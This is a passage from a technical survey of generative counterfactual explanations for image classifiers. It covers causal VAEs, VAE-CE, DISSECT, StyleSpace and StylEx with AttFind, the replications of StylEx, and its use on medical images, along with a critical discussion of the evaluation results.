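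### Threes, eights and clothes

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a neural network that distinguished 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. To choose the number of latent features, they first trained the VAE for fidelity alone, adding features until fidelity stopped improving. Then they converted features from remainder to causal, one at a time, and raised λ each time to restore fidelity. They stopped when the mutual information levelled off, which left one causal feature and seven others, with λ = 0.05.

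Varying the causal feature turned 3s into 8s and changed the classifier's prediction, while slant and stroke thickness stayed the same. Varying the other seven features changed slant, thickness and similar aspects of style, but not the prediction. Heatmaps of the same digits could not distinguish a loop from the thickness of its stroke, because both occupy the same pixels.

An 8 closes the two loops that a 3 leaves open, and the method found this difference without labels for loops. But nobody knew in advance what the network relied on. Because it classifies nearly every digit correctly, almost any edit that turns a convincing 3 into a convincing 8 will change its output. The single causal feature closes both loops, so it can't show whether the network relies on the upper loop, the lower one or both. Switching the sex of a hip bone has the same limitation.

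A model for the digits 1, 4 and 9 had two causal features. Raising one made the left branch of a 4 curve over until it closed the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed in place.

The most informative checks come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with a classifier for T-shirts, dresses and coats that was 95.2% accurate. The generative model had two causal latent features and four others. Mutual information was high for the causal features and low for the others, but training had aimed for this result. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also replaced one latent feature at a time with a random value and ran the classifier on the decoded pictures. Accuracy fell considerably when they replaced a causal feature and hardly at all when they replaced any other. They also report accuracy on unedited reconstructions, so the effect of replacing a feature can be separated from the effect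 of reconstruction.

For three classes, the mutual information can be at most 1.10. The causal features reached about 1.03, which leaves at most 0.07 for the other four features. From the 1.03, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculate that someone who knew only the causal features could predict the classifier's output with an error below 5%. This holds for decoded pictures, which may differ from the originals. When the researchers made the VAE much smaller, its causal feature still changed the classifier's output, but the decoded clothes corresponded only weakly to the training pictures.

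### Line drawings with one latent feature per line

In *VAE-CE*, Poels and Menkovski (2021) aimed for one latent feature for each property that defines a class. They invented ten classes of drawings made from eight possible lines, each with its own length, orientation and position. Each class is a particular combination of lines, and one class has two variants. A program bends the lines, rotates the shape slightly and varies the stroke width, so the drawings look handwritten. It produced 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. They know exactly which lines differ between any two drawings.

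The model is a VAE that classifies images itself, using eight class-related latent features, rather than explaining an existing classifier. Another eight features hold the rest of the image information, and training discourages them from carrying class information, much as in ICAM. On the line drawings, a simple classifier could still predict the class from these other eight features 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

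To tie each class-related feature to one line, Poels and Menkovski first trained a change discriminator, a network that predicts whether two images differ by exactly one line. They made its 100,000 training pairs by hiding lines so that the images differed by one line in good pairs and by none or several in bad pairs. The network classified 96.4% of test pairs correctly, according to the supplement to *VAE-CE*.

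The VAE then trains as follows, in addition to its usual objective:

1. Encode two different images.
2. Build two new codes by taking each class-related feature at random from one image or the other, in such a way that the new codes differ in only one feature. Give both codes the same remainder.
3. Decode both codes.
4. Adjust the encoders and the decoder so that the change discriminator sees exactly one changed line and an ordinary GAN discriminator takes both images for real.

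Without the GAN discriminator, the VAE could learn to generate strange images that merely fool the change discriminator. The penalty for a bad change is smaller when the two values of the differing feature are close together, because a small difference may be meaningless.

### Changing one line at a time

To explain why a drawing belongs to one class and not another, VAE-CE compares it with an example from the other class, by default the second most likely class. Of the examples with a class probability above 0.95, it uses the one whose class-related features are closest to the drawing's, since a similar example should require fewer changes.

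Poels and Menkovski tested this choice with the class that has two variants. One variant shares more lines with classes 7 and 8 than the other, and the model picked it for 93.8% of drawings from those classes. It picked the same variant for 79.0% of drawings from the remaining classes, which share equally many lines with both variants. The choice seems to depend on shared lines, but something else also makes the model pick that variant more often.

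The explanation is a sequence of decoded images that leads from the drawing to the class-related features of the example, with the remainder fixed. Mixing the two codes gradually would change every differing line at once. VAE-CE instead switches features completely from one value to the other, singly or in groups, and searches for the best order. The cost of each step is

$$\big[0.5\,(1 - p_{\text{real}}) + (1 - p_{\text{one}})\big]\,k$$

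where p_real is the probability that the resulting image is real, p_one is the probability that exactly one line has changed, and k is the number of features switched. The cheapest sequence becomes the explanation. Eight features give 256 possible states and 6,305 possible steps, which a computer can search easily. Twenty features would give over a million states and about 3.5 billion steps, so the search works only for short codes.

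The drawing program can also produce ideal sequences, so Poels and Menkovski could score the explanations against them. Their alignment cost is the sum of squared pixel differences between a sequence and the closest ideal one, so lower is better. The other models in the comparison share VAE-CE's basic design but use different information about the lines, or none.

| Information used in training | Gradual mixing | One feature at a time | Cheapest sequence |
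|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 27.53 | 27.66 | 26.87 |
| Label for every line | 26.95 | 25.38 | 23.86 |
| Pairs that share a given line | 27.87 | 28.90 | 26.52 |
| Pairs that differ in one line | 26.84 | 26.22 | 23.24 |
| Change discriminator (VAE-CE) | 28.96 | 21.78 | 19.92 |

VAE-CE has the lowest cost, and both its training and its search contribute. The training helps only when features change separately; with gradual mixing, VAE-CE is the worst of the five models. A cost of 19.92 is hard to judge in absolute terms, because blurred lines add to the cost even when they change in the right order. Poels and Menkovski also used this cost, on other pairs of drawings, to choose the settings of all five models, which requires a program that draws the ideal answer.

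The mutual information gap measures the code more directly. For each line, it compares how much information the two most informative latent features carry about that line. It would be 1 if one feature held all the information and the others held none. VAE-CE reached 0.49, against 0.12 for the model with just class labels, so it only partly recovered the eight lines. Some of the shortfall may come from the data, because lines that appear together in the same classes also predict each other. VAE-CE scored higher on this measure, but classification accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.3% and reconstruction error rose from 11.9 to 14.5.

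MNIST doesn't list the lines in each digit, so Poels and Menkovski thinned each digit to a skeleton, followed the skeleton until it turned too sharply, and treated each such stretch as a line. They hid some of these lines to make 60,000 pairs, and the change discriminator was right on 87.1% of them. The sequences often changed individual strokes where other models changed several at once, but they were noisier than before, especially when changing a 0 into a 4. Poels and Menkovski could judge these sequences only by eye because they had no ideal sequences for real digits.

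The pairs also limit what VAE-CE can discover, because they define in advance what counts as a single change. Someone who doesn't suspect that a property matters won't make pairs that differ in it.

### Several traversals for one classifier

Finding properties that nobody suspected is important when a classifier has learnt an artefact. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and earlier research had found melanoma classifiers that responded to these surgical markings. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) looks for several such properties at once, without labels or specially made pairs.

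DISSECT explains an existing classifier with a GAN whose generator works as a decoder. The generator takes an image's code, a choice of one of several traversals, and the probability that the classifier should give to the generated image. A traversal raises the requested probability in steps while the image's code stays fixed. DISSECT therefore changes an extra input to the decoder instead of one number in the code, but it produces the same kind of picture sequence.

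Training combines five objectives. The classifier's probability for the edited image must be close to the requested one. If the requested probability is the one the image already has, the image must stay unchanged. If an image is edited and the original probability is then requested, the result must match the original image. A GAN discriminator must classify the edited image as real. A network called the disentangler receives an image before and after an edit and must identify which traversal was used. It trains together with the generator, so traversals with similar effects raise the loss.

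The first four demands come from Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration (EPE), an earlier system that learns a single traversal. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also built a version of EPE with several traversals but no disentangler, which shows what the disentangler adds. They judged the results by five criteria:

| Criterion | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Importance | How closely the classifier's probability follows the requested one, and how often the edited image lands in the requested class |
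| Realism | Whether a new classifier can distinguish edited images from real ones, and how far the two sets differ statistically |
| Distinctness | Whether a new classifier can identify the traversal from the images before and after |
| Substitutability | How well a classifier trained only on edited images does on real ones |
| Stability | How much the edit changes after slight noise in the original image |

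The first test used 3D Shapes, computer-drawn scenes of an object in a room. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a classifier to output yes if the object was red or the floor was cyan, so a correct explanation had to include both colours. One of DISSECT's two traversals turned the floor cyan and the other turned the object red. The extended EPE's two traversals both made the same change as each other.

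One VAE in the comparison also had perfect distinctness, but the classifier was right on only 50% of its edited images, no better than chance. Its traversals were easy to tell apart but mostly unrelated to the classifier's decision.

In the opposite direction, from yes to no, both colours must change in a scene with a red object on a cyan floor. DISSECT changed both in each traversal, to dark orange and lime in one and to violet and magenta in the other. The traversals were again distinct, but they no longer changed separate properties.

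### A planted artefact in synthetic skin images

For a test closer to medicine, Ghandeharioun and colleagues created SynthDerm, a set of more than 2,600 small computer-drawn images of skin lesions. A lesion counts as melanoma if it is asymmetrical, has a jagged border, has more than one colour or does not fit into a square of 40 × 40 pixels. Any other lesion is benign. Surgical markings don't affect the label but appear more often on melanoma images, which makes them a confounder. The researchers trained a classifier on these images and gave DISSECT five traversals, as many as there were properties to find.

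The traversals corresponded to the four properties in the rule (colour, diameter, asymmetry and border) and to a mixture of colour and the artefact, surgical markings. The extended EPE converged on a single change that only vaguely resembled the true properties.

| Measurement | EPE | EPE with several traversals | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images in the requested class | 80.7% | 95.3% | 97.8% |
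| Traversals correctly identified (recall) | not applicable | 0.7% | 74.6% |
| Accuracy on real images after training on edited ones | 74.4% | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Statistical distance from real images (lower is better) | 23.8 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| Change in the edit after slight noise (lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.239 | 0.338 |

The largest difference is in recall. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also report accuracy for the same task, which was 85.1% for the extended EPE and 96.0% for DISSECT. The gap in accuracy looks small because a classifier that never identifies any traversal can apparently reach 85.1%. Another model in the comparison had that accuracy with a recall of zero.

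Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that DISSECT performs best in every category. The last two rows do not support this claim, although the first of them, the statistical distance, means little here because it relies on a network trained on photographs. A new classifier couldn't distinguish any of the three methods' edited images from real ones.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that surgical markings affect the classifier's decisions. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They added the markings to the images, but the classifier could have ignored them, since the other four properties completely determine the label. The traversal that adds markings also changes colour, and uneven colour is a sign of melanoma under the rule, so the colour change might explain the higher score. They could settle the question by using the program that draws the images to produce the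 same lesion with and without markings, but they report no such comparison.

The mixture also shows that distinctness is a weaker requirement than disentanglement. The disentangler only has to identify which traversal produced an edit, and it can do so even when a traversal changes two properties together, as long as no other traversal makes the same combined change.

### A planted bias in photographs

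The third test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a smile classifier on a biased selection in which every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe, and everyone else had dark hair and no fringe. One of DISSECT's two traversals mainly made the hair blond, and the other shifted the images towards having a fringe. A new classifier identified DISSECT's traversals with a recall of 96.1%, compared with 15.2% for the extended EPE, whose two traversals again converged.

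This is good evidence that DISSECT can find two planted biases in real photographs, but it doesn't show that the classifier used only those two. Smiling also separated the two groups, but there were only two traversals and both changed hair, so the mouth had no traversal of its own. According to the DISSECT paper, the method is not guaranteed to find every bias.

The result also depends on the weight of the disentangler. Recall was 15.2% at a weight of zero, 82.4% at 0.1 and 97.7% at 1. At 10, the traversals were still easy to identify, but the images were badly degraded. A new classifier could distinguish them from real photographs with 98% accuracy, and the classifier under study put only 52% of them in the requested class. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose a weight of 2 for the faces after inspecting images and training curves. Someone without known biases to look for could do the same,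 but would have less idea of what a good result looks like.

### What carries over to photographs

A failure on artificial images is strong evidence against a method. If two of its traversals can't separate object colour from floor colour, there is little reason to trust the method on images of cat and dog faces.

Success on artificial images carries over less well to real ones, because artificial images make the task easier in several ways. In 3D Shapes, a program controls each factor and the two colours are independent, whereas many properties in photographs are correlated, which makes entangled codes more likely. The drawn images contain less fine detail for the decoder to lose. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also knew how many traversals to request and which properties to look for in them. A person who sees an unfamiliar change in a retina doesn't have this information. Ghandeharioun and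 colleagues say that studies with human viewers would still be needed to confirm that the traversals are meaningful.

Success is also harder to measure on photographs. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that no definitive metric exists for real data when the true counterfactual image is unavailable, so readers must compare its edited faces with earlier ones by eye. Newer work measures properties of the edited images instead. *LeapFactual* (2025) compares shape measurements of handwritten digits before and after the edit, using the reconstruction as the starting point. For faces, *DifCluE* (2025) relies on a separate network trained to recognise CelebA's 40 attributes, which can also make mistakes.

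The simplest images in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) show a square on a plain background, and the brightness of the square and the background can be read exactly from the pixels. The paper also uses faces, for which it assumes an encoder that measures how blond and how male a person looks. Errors in such an encoder can make a good edit look bad or hide an unwanted change.

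Adding a known difference to real photographs avoids part of this problem. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) includes a test in which some images carry a copyright tag at a known location, so a method that changes other parts of the picture has visibly failed to find the difference. The same kind of test can help interpret a negative result. If no traversal of a skin classifier changes the surgical markings, the classifier may ignore them or the decoder may be unable to draw them. If the method also misses the markings in a classifier that researchers deliberately made to depend on them, its failure to show them in the original classifier is no evidence that the original ignores them.

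## Cats and dogs, leaves and retinas: training the generator with the classifier

A traversal can only show properties that the decoder can draw. When an ordinary GAN trains on photographs of retinas, its objective doesn't refer to the disease that a classifier detects, so the signs of that disease may be missing from every decoded image. In medXGAN, feedback from the classifier helped the generator draw these signs, but the method then changed them all together. StylEx, which Oran Lang and colleagues at Google Research describe in *Explaining in Style*, also trains the generator with the classifier. It then searches the generator's latent features one by one for those that change the classifier score most.

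### StyleGAN2 and StyleSpace

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces very realistic images. Its generator works in layers, from a 4 × 4 grid up to full resolution. Each layer contains many channels, each a grid recording how strongly some pattern is present at each position.

In a traditional GAN, the random numbers enter only at the generator's first layer. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, in which an eight-layer mapping network first turns the random list z into another list, w. For each layer of the generator, a learned transformation then turns w into "styles", numbers that adjust the layer's channels. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) introduced StyleGAN2, which applies the styles by scaling each layer's weights, with one style value per channel.

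In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) called the space of all these style values StyleSpace. In a generator for images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, w has 512 numbers and StyleSpace has 9,088. Of these, 6,048 control the channels that form the picture, and 3,040 control the layers that convert channels into colours. Changing one number in w alters style values throughout the generator, whereas each style value acts on a single channel. The style values are the latent features that StylEx edits.

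To find out whether z, w or the style values separate visual properties best, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and ran 40 existing classifiers on them, for properties such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick. They kept the 31 properties that were common enough and trained models to predict each one from each code. They then scored the codes on three measures, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent feature captures at most one property, completeness is the degree to which each property depends on at most one latent feature, and informativeness is how accurately the code predicts the properties.

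| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style values | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

StyleSpace is clearly the best of the three, but a score of 0.75 still leaves some entanglement. The measurement also covers only 31 properties that people had already named. A style value that changes both grey hair and collar shape would look disentangled if none of the classifiers measured collars.

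Wu and colleagues also checked where in the picture each style value acts by comparing the pixels that respond to it with a map of regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 style values acted consistently on one region. Separate values controlled whether an ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring. In a model of bedrooms, only 421 of 5,376 style values acted consistently on one region. None of the 3,040 style values for colour conversion had a local effect.

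To find the style value for a named property, Wu and colleagues took faces that clearly show it and compared their style values with those of generated faces in general:

$$\delta = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \theta = \frac{|\text{mean of } \delta|}{\text{standard deviation of } \delta}$$

Here, s is a style value in one of the chosen faces, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over all generated faces. A high θ means that the chosen faces consistently have unusual values. Wu and colleagues found at least one style value that controlled the property by itself for 16 of 26 properties, but none for the other ten, which include "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". People judge age from hair, skin and much else, so explaining an age classifier will probably take several latent features.

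### Adding an encoder and the classifier score

StyleGAN2 has no encoder, so Wu and colleagues tried to reproduce real photographs by searching for a suitable code. Searching directly for style values gave the most accurate reconstructions, but editing them produced unnatural images, probably because the search had found combinations of style values that the generator never normally uses. Searching for w instead gave less accurate reconstructions that were easier to edit.

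StylEx trains an encoder that outputs w, and the style values follow from it. A photograph x passes through the system as follows.

1. The encoder E turns x into w.
2. The classifier C, which is already trained and stays fixed, scores x. The program appends its output C(x) to w.
3. The learned transformations turn the combined list into style values.
4. The generator G turns the style values into the reconstruction x′.

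The transformations are linear apart from a constant, so for two classes each style value has the form

$$s_k = a_k \cdot w + b_k\, C(x) + c_k$$

where training sets the weights a_k, b_k and the constant c_k. Every style value can therefore vary directly with the classifier's output. According to *Explaining in Style*, this helps StyleSpace to include more features that affect the classifier's decision. The decoder for hip bones also received the class as an input, but as a label with two values, whereas StylEx supplies a score that can take any value in between.

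A drawback of the extra input is that a generator given a high score for disease could draw typical signs of the disease instead of the ones in the original photograph. The reconstruction loss discourages this by penalising differences from that photograph.

### The losses

Encoder, generator and discriminator train together to reduce the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

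The adversarial loss, L_adv, is the usual contest between generator and discriminator. It pushes decoded images towards looking real.

L_reg is path length regularisation, from StyleGAN2. It penalises the generator when equal steps in w change the image by very different amounts. *Generation and Simulation of Yeast Microscopy Imagery with Deep Learning* (2021) describes strong distortion of this kind as evidence of poor local conditioning, meaning that some small changes in the input alter the output too much and others too little. An edit of fixed size would then be hard to interpret, because it might be invisible in one photograph and drastic in another.

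The reconstruction loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \|x' - x\|_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x', x) + \|E(x') - E(x)\|_1$$

The first part adds up the absolute differences between pixels. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the two images by how another neural network responds to them, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The last part requires the encoder to give the reconstruction nearly the same code as the original.

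A generator trained with these losses can still leave out what matters for the class. Suppose a disease shows as a few yellow spots that cover 200 pixels of a 256 × 256 retinal photograph, or 0.3% of the picture. Leaving out the spots increases the pixel loss only slightly. The discriminator would also classify the image as real, since many real retinas have no spots.

The classifier loss, L_cls, penalises such omissions:

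$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big] = \sum_{j} C_j(x') \log \frac{C_j(x')}{C_j(x)}$$

where C_j is the probability of class j. If the classifier gives the photograph a 0.9 probability of disease and the reconstruction 0.3, the loss is about 1.03. If the reconstruction scores 0.85, the loss is about 0.01. The classifier loss is therefore a penalty on the reconstruction gap, and the generator can reduce it by drawing the spots. It could also reduce it by adding some faint pattern that raises the score without resembling the disease, which is one reason to be wary when the same classifier later judges the edits.

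### AttFind

After training, a search called AttFind selects the latent features that push the classifier towards a chosen class y. For cats and dogs, it runs once for each class. When y is dog, it uses pictures that the classifier classifies as cats and proceeds as follows.

1. Start with these pictures and an empty list of latent features.
2. In each picture, raise one latent feature by a fixed amount, decode the result and record the change in the logit for dog. Lower the same feature and record the change again. Do this for every latent feature that isn't on the list.
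3. Average the changes over the pictures, separately for each latent feature and direction.
4. Discard a latent feature if both its averages are positive, because raising it and lowering it then have the same effect.
5. Add the latent feature with the largest average to the list, together with its direction.
6. Remove every picture in which this edit raised the logit by more than a threshold t. That one latent feature is enough to explain those pictures.
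7. Repeat with the remaining pictures until none are left or the list has reached a set length, M.

*Explaining in Style* notes that the average in step 3 estimates the average causal effect of changing a latent feature.

Removing pictures in step 6 changes which latent features reach the list. The example below uses four cat pictures, a threshold of 1, and three latent features with invented effects on the logit for dog.

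| Latent feature | Picture A | Picture B | Picture C | Picture D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears fold over | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| Ear tips become rounder | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Mouth opens | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.70 |

Folding the ears has the largest average effect, so AttFind lists it first and drops pictures A and B. In the remaining two pictures, opening the mouth has an average effect of 1.15, while rounder ear tips have only 0.10. AttFind puts the mouth second, where a plain ranking would have put the ear tips. The final list covers more pictures with fewer, more varied features.

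For the same reason, AttFind's list can leave out properties that affect the classifier. In this example, the classifier responds strongly to rounder ear tips in pictures A and B, but the search ends once the mouth has accounted for C and D, so rounder ear tips don't appear on the list.

The printed algorithm measures score changes from the original photograph, so the reconstruction gap can cause errors in step 4. Suppose decoding alone raises the logit for dog by 0.3, and a latent feature truly adds 0.2 when raised and subtracts 0.2 when lowered. The recorded changes are then +0.5 and +0.1, and step 4 discards the feature even though its effect is consistent. The printed loop also seems to contain a slip. It continues while the list is too short *or* pictures remain, whereas the text describes a search that stops as soon as either condition fails.

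AttFind takes a lot of computation. With 6,048 latent features, as in the face model that Wu and colleagues studied, each photograph requires 12,096 edited images, or about three million for 250 photographs. The score changes for one photograph do not depend on which others remain, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them in later rounds. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), which describes another group's version of StylEx for chest X-rays, modifies the search to make it more efficient.

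### Explaining a single image

AttFind's list describes how the classifier behaves over many images. *Explaining in Style* also offers two ways to explain a single decision, such as why the classifier called one leaf sick.

Independent selection changes each listed latent feature separately in that image and shows those with the largest effects. In one example, five latent features each considerably changed a perceived-age classifier's score for a face. They were not the ones with the largest average effects over all faces, so an explanation based on averages alone would have missed them.

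Subset selection looks for several changes that work together. It applies the change with the largest effect, then keeps adding whichever remaining change has the largest effect on the updated image until the predicted class flips. For one sick leaf, three changes with small individual effects together flipped the prediction to healthy. With ten latent features there are 1,024 possible combinations, but this search tests at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. It can therefore miss a better combination, such as two changes with little effect separately but a large effect together.

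### Ears, rot and glasses

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to seven classifiers, each at least 95% accurate. The classifiers distinguished cats from dogs, species of wild cat, perceived gender, perceived age, healthy from sick leaves, retinas with and without diabetic macular edema (DME, a swelling of the central retina), and 200 species of bird.

For cats and dogs, the leading latent features changed whether the mouth was open, how narrow the pupils were and whether the ears were pointed or folded. The *Explaining in Style* project page labels the top two features for leaves "base leaf color" and "rotten apex", and the top two for retinas "exudates" (yellowish deposits) and "cotton wool" (pale fluffy patches). Lang and Mosseri point out that hard exudates are a well-known marker of DME. This agreement with medical knowledge is encouraging, but the researchers chose the names, and specialists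 would need to confirm them.

The method was also not designed to match known signs of disease. Lang and colleagues stress that editing an image to change the classifier's output does not necessarily change how probable the class would be in reality. For example, one of the age classifier's leading latent features adds or removes glasses. Adding them makes the classifier more likely to call a face old, even though wearing glasses does not make a person older. Glasses may have been more common on the older faces in the training photographs, which would make them a confounder that the classifier has learnt to use.

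### What viewers could recognise

A latent feature is useful as an explanation only if people can see what it changes. Lang and colleagues tested this with short animations. On the left, participants saw two animations of the same latent feature changing. On the right, they saw one animation of that feature and one of another, and had to pick the one that matched the left. They could do this only if the feature looked similar from picture to picture and different from the other feature. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

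For comparison, Lang and colleagues selected latent features from an ordinary StyleGAN2 using the method of Wu and colleagues, which picks the features whose values differ most between the classes. They used the top six features from each method.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' method | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.96 |
| Perceived age | 0.85 | 0.983 |
| Leaves | 0.91 | 0.916 |
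| Cats and dogs | 0.65 | 0.933 |

On cats and dogs, StylEx did much better than the other method, which was not far above guessing. On leaves, the two were nearly equal. The study compares whole systems that differ in both how the generator was trained and how the latent features were selected, so its results don't show which difference caused the improvement.

In a second test, different participants described each change in one to four words, which is harder than matching two animations. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top latent feature of the age classifier. For all but one of StylEx's latent features, all participants' descriptions of the feature shared a word, compared with fewer than half of the features from the method of Wu and colleagues. The test covered only faces, cats and dogs, because lay participants would be familiar with them, so it doesn't show whether people can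 name changes in a retina.

### How often the edits changed the prediction

A property can be easy to recognise without mattering to the classifier. Lang and colleagues therefore measured how often changing up to ten latent features together flipped each classifier's decision, using 1,000 random images per classifier. They tested the full StylEx, AttFind on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier, and the selection method of Wu and colleagues.

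| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection | AttFind, generator trained without the classifier | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cats | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

A change that people can see and name can have little effect on the classifier. On leaves, participants recognised both methods' latent features equally well, but changing the features chosen by Wu and colleagues' method flipped 14.6% of the predictions, while changing those chosen by StylEx flipped 91.2%.

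The first two columns of percentages compare two ways of selecting latent features, both using standard StyleGAN2 generators. Wu and colleagues' method selects features whose values differ between the classes, while AttFind selects features that change the classifier's score when edited. For perceived gender, the flip rate is 14.3% with Wu and colleagues' method and 82.7% with AttFind. AttFind should do well on this test because it selects features by their effect on the score, but the size of the gap shows that differences between classes can be a poor guide to what changes a classifier's score.

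The 25.0% flip rate for cats and dogs is the lowest for the full system. Lang and colleagues attribute it to the large visual differences between the two animals. If the ears, eyes, mouth and fur all indicate a cat, changing ten latent features may leave enough evidence for the classifier to still predict "cat". Changing 40 raised the flip rate to 94%, but the average viewer is unlikely to follow that many simultaneous changes, and the resulting image comes close to simply showing a dog.

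A 100% flip rate for retinas means that, for every image, some combination of up to ten changes was enough to reverse the prediction. It doesn't show that each change mattered or that the classifier uses nothing else. Classifier feedback during training may also have made the predictions easier to flip.

### Why the retinas stayed healthy

The rows for faces show almost no benefit from training the generator with the classifier. An ordinary StyleGAN2 already generates beards, grey hair and glasses, because they are conspicuous and the discriminator could tell generated faces from real ones if they were always missing. AttFind only has to find the latent features that control them.

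For retinas, the flip rate drops from 100% to zero when the generator trains without the classifier. Lang and colleagues found that this generator's images had collapsed to a single class, "healthy", so no change to its latent features could make a retina look diseased. A photograph of a diseased retina would look healthy after decoding, even before any edit.

The 0% result occurred because the decoder could not draw the disease, and the same search succeeded once the generator could. An analyst who saw only the 0% might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on something too subtle or complicated for single latent features to capture. Scoring the unedited reconstructions of diseased retinas would have revealed the problem.

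The smaller improvements fit this explanation. The figure for leaves rose from 58.2% to 91.2% and the figure for wild cats from 18.9% to 66.7%, and the classes in both data sets can depend on fairly fine detail, such as a rotten leaf tip. But the comparison removes both the classifier loss and the classifier score that the generator receives as an input, so it shows only their combined effect.

### Two attempts at replication

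Google published a notebook with the AttFind search and a trained model for perceived age, but not the training code, which depended on internal software. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, therefore rebuilt the system in PyTorch, a different programming framework, and transferred the published weights into it.

With those weights, AttFind found the same top four latent features for the age classifier, which changed skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. For one face, the original paper gave a probability of 17%, but the rebuilt classifier and Google's own notebook both gave 39%. Van de Geijn and colleagues also repeated the user studies, with 30 participants in each. In the matching test, participants answered correctly 94% of the time for perceived gender and 97.8% for perceived age, close to the original 96% and 98.3%. The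 age animations came from the original supplementary material, so the age result confirms that other people can recognise the published changes, but not that a newly trained model would find equally clear ones.

Training a new model was much harder. Lang and colleagues had needed about a week on eight graphics processors, so the replication used 32 × 32 pixel images of handwritten 8s and 9s. The reconstruction error often stopped improving for long periods, and some runs did not recover within 50,000 steps. One run converged, but its classifier predicted 8 for every image, so the model had in effect trained without a classifier. The replication also used a different form of adversarial loss from the original paper, which may have affected the stability of training.

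Van de Geijn and colleagues therefore could not test the claim that training with the classifier improves StyleSpace, and they did not have time to run AttFind on their new model. They think the method could be applied in many fields but is impractical, because each new field requires days or weeks of training. They also note that AttFind does not depend on a GAN and should work with other autoencoders.

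Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a separate paper with the same title, came closer to testing the whole method. They wrote their own training code and trained models on three data sets at a much lower resolution than the original. Participants in a 54-person study could identify the changes "to a certain degree". The team concludes that the results support the original claims that the latent features are distinct and sufficient to flip predictions, but warns that its images were too small and too poor in quality to compare directly with the original figures.

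They also measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical distance between generated and real images, and found that it rose with the number of latent features changed, so images with more changes were less like real photographs. This makes the 94% flip rate for cats and dogs harder to interpret, because after 40 changes the classifier may be responding partly to the unnatural look of the picture.

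## Medical images: naming the changed feature and finding confounders

Almost anyone can name the changes that StylEx makes to pictures of cats and dogs. Naming the changes in a photograph of a retina may take an ophthalmologist, and the classifier's response may result from how the clinic took the picture or which patients the clinic saw. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers and asked a panel of specialists to interpret the results.

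They first train a classifier, then train StylEx on the same images with feedback from that classifier. They then search for the latent features that most affect the classifier's score, and finally show the edited images to the panel.

| Images | What the classifier predicts | AUC | Latent features found | Discussed by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye (Los Angeles) | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
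| | High blood sugar (HbA1c of 9% or more) | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| | Low haemoglobin (below 11 g/dL) | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina (UK Biobank) | Sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| | Smoking | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| | High systolic blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray (India and US) | Any abnormality | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray (Boston) | Black or other self-reported race | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random positive image than to a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Lang and colleagues wanted classifiers above roughly 0.8, to be sure each had learnt something worth explaining. The classifiers for blood sugar and smoking are clearly below that. Edits can still show what those two classifiers respond to, but they are weaker evidence about diabetes or smoking.

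### From 5,952 latent features to fifteen

The supplement to the preprint by Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) gives the selection rule. The generator has 5,952 style values. The team discarded the first 2,048, which belong to the generator's first two layers, because they tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. The program then raised and lowered each remaining value by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, 500 from each class, and counted the images in which the classifier's probability changed by more than 0.15.

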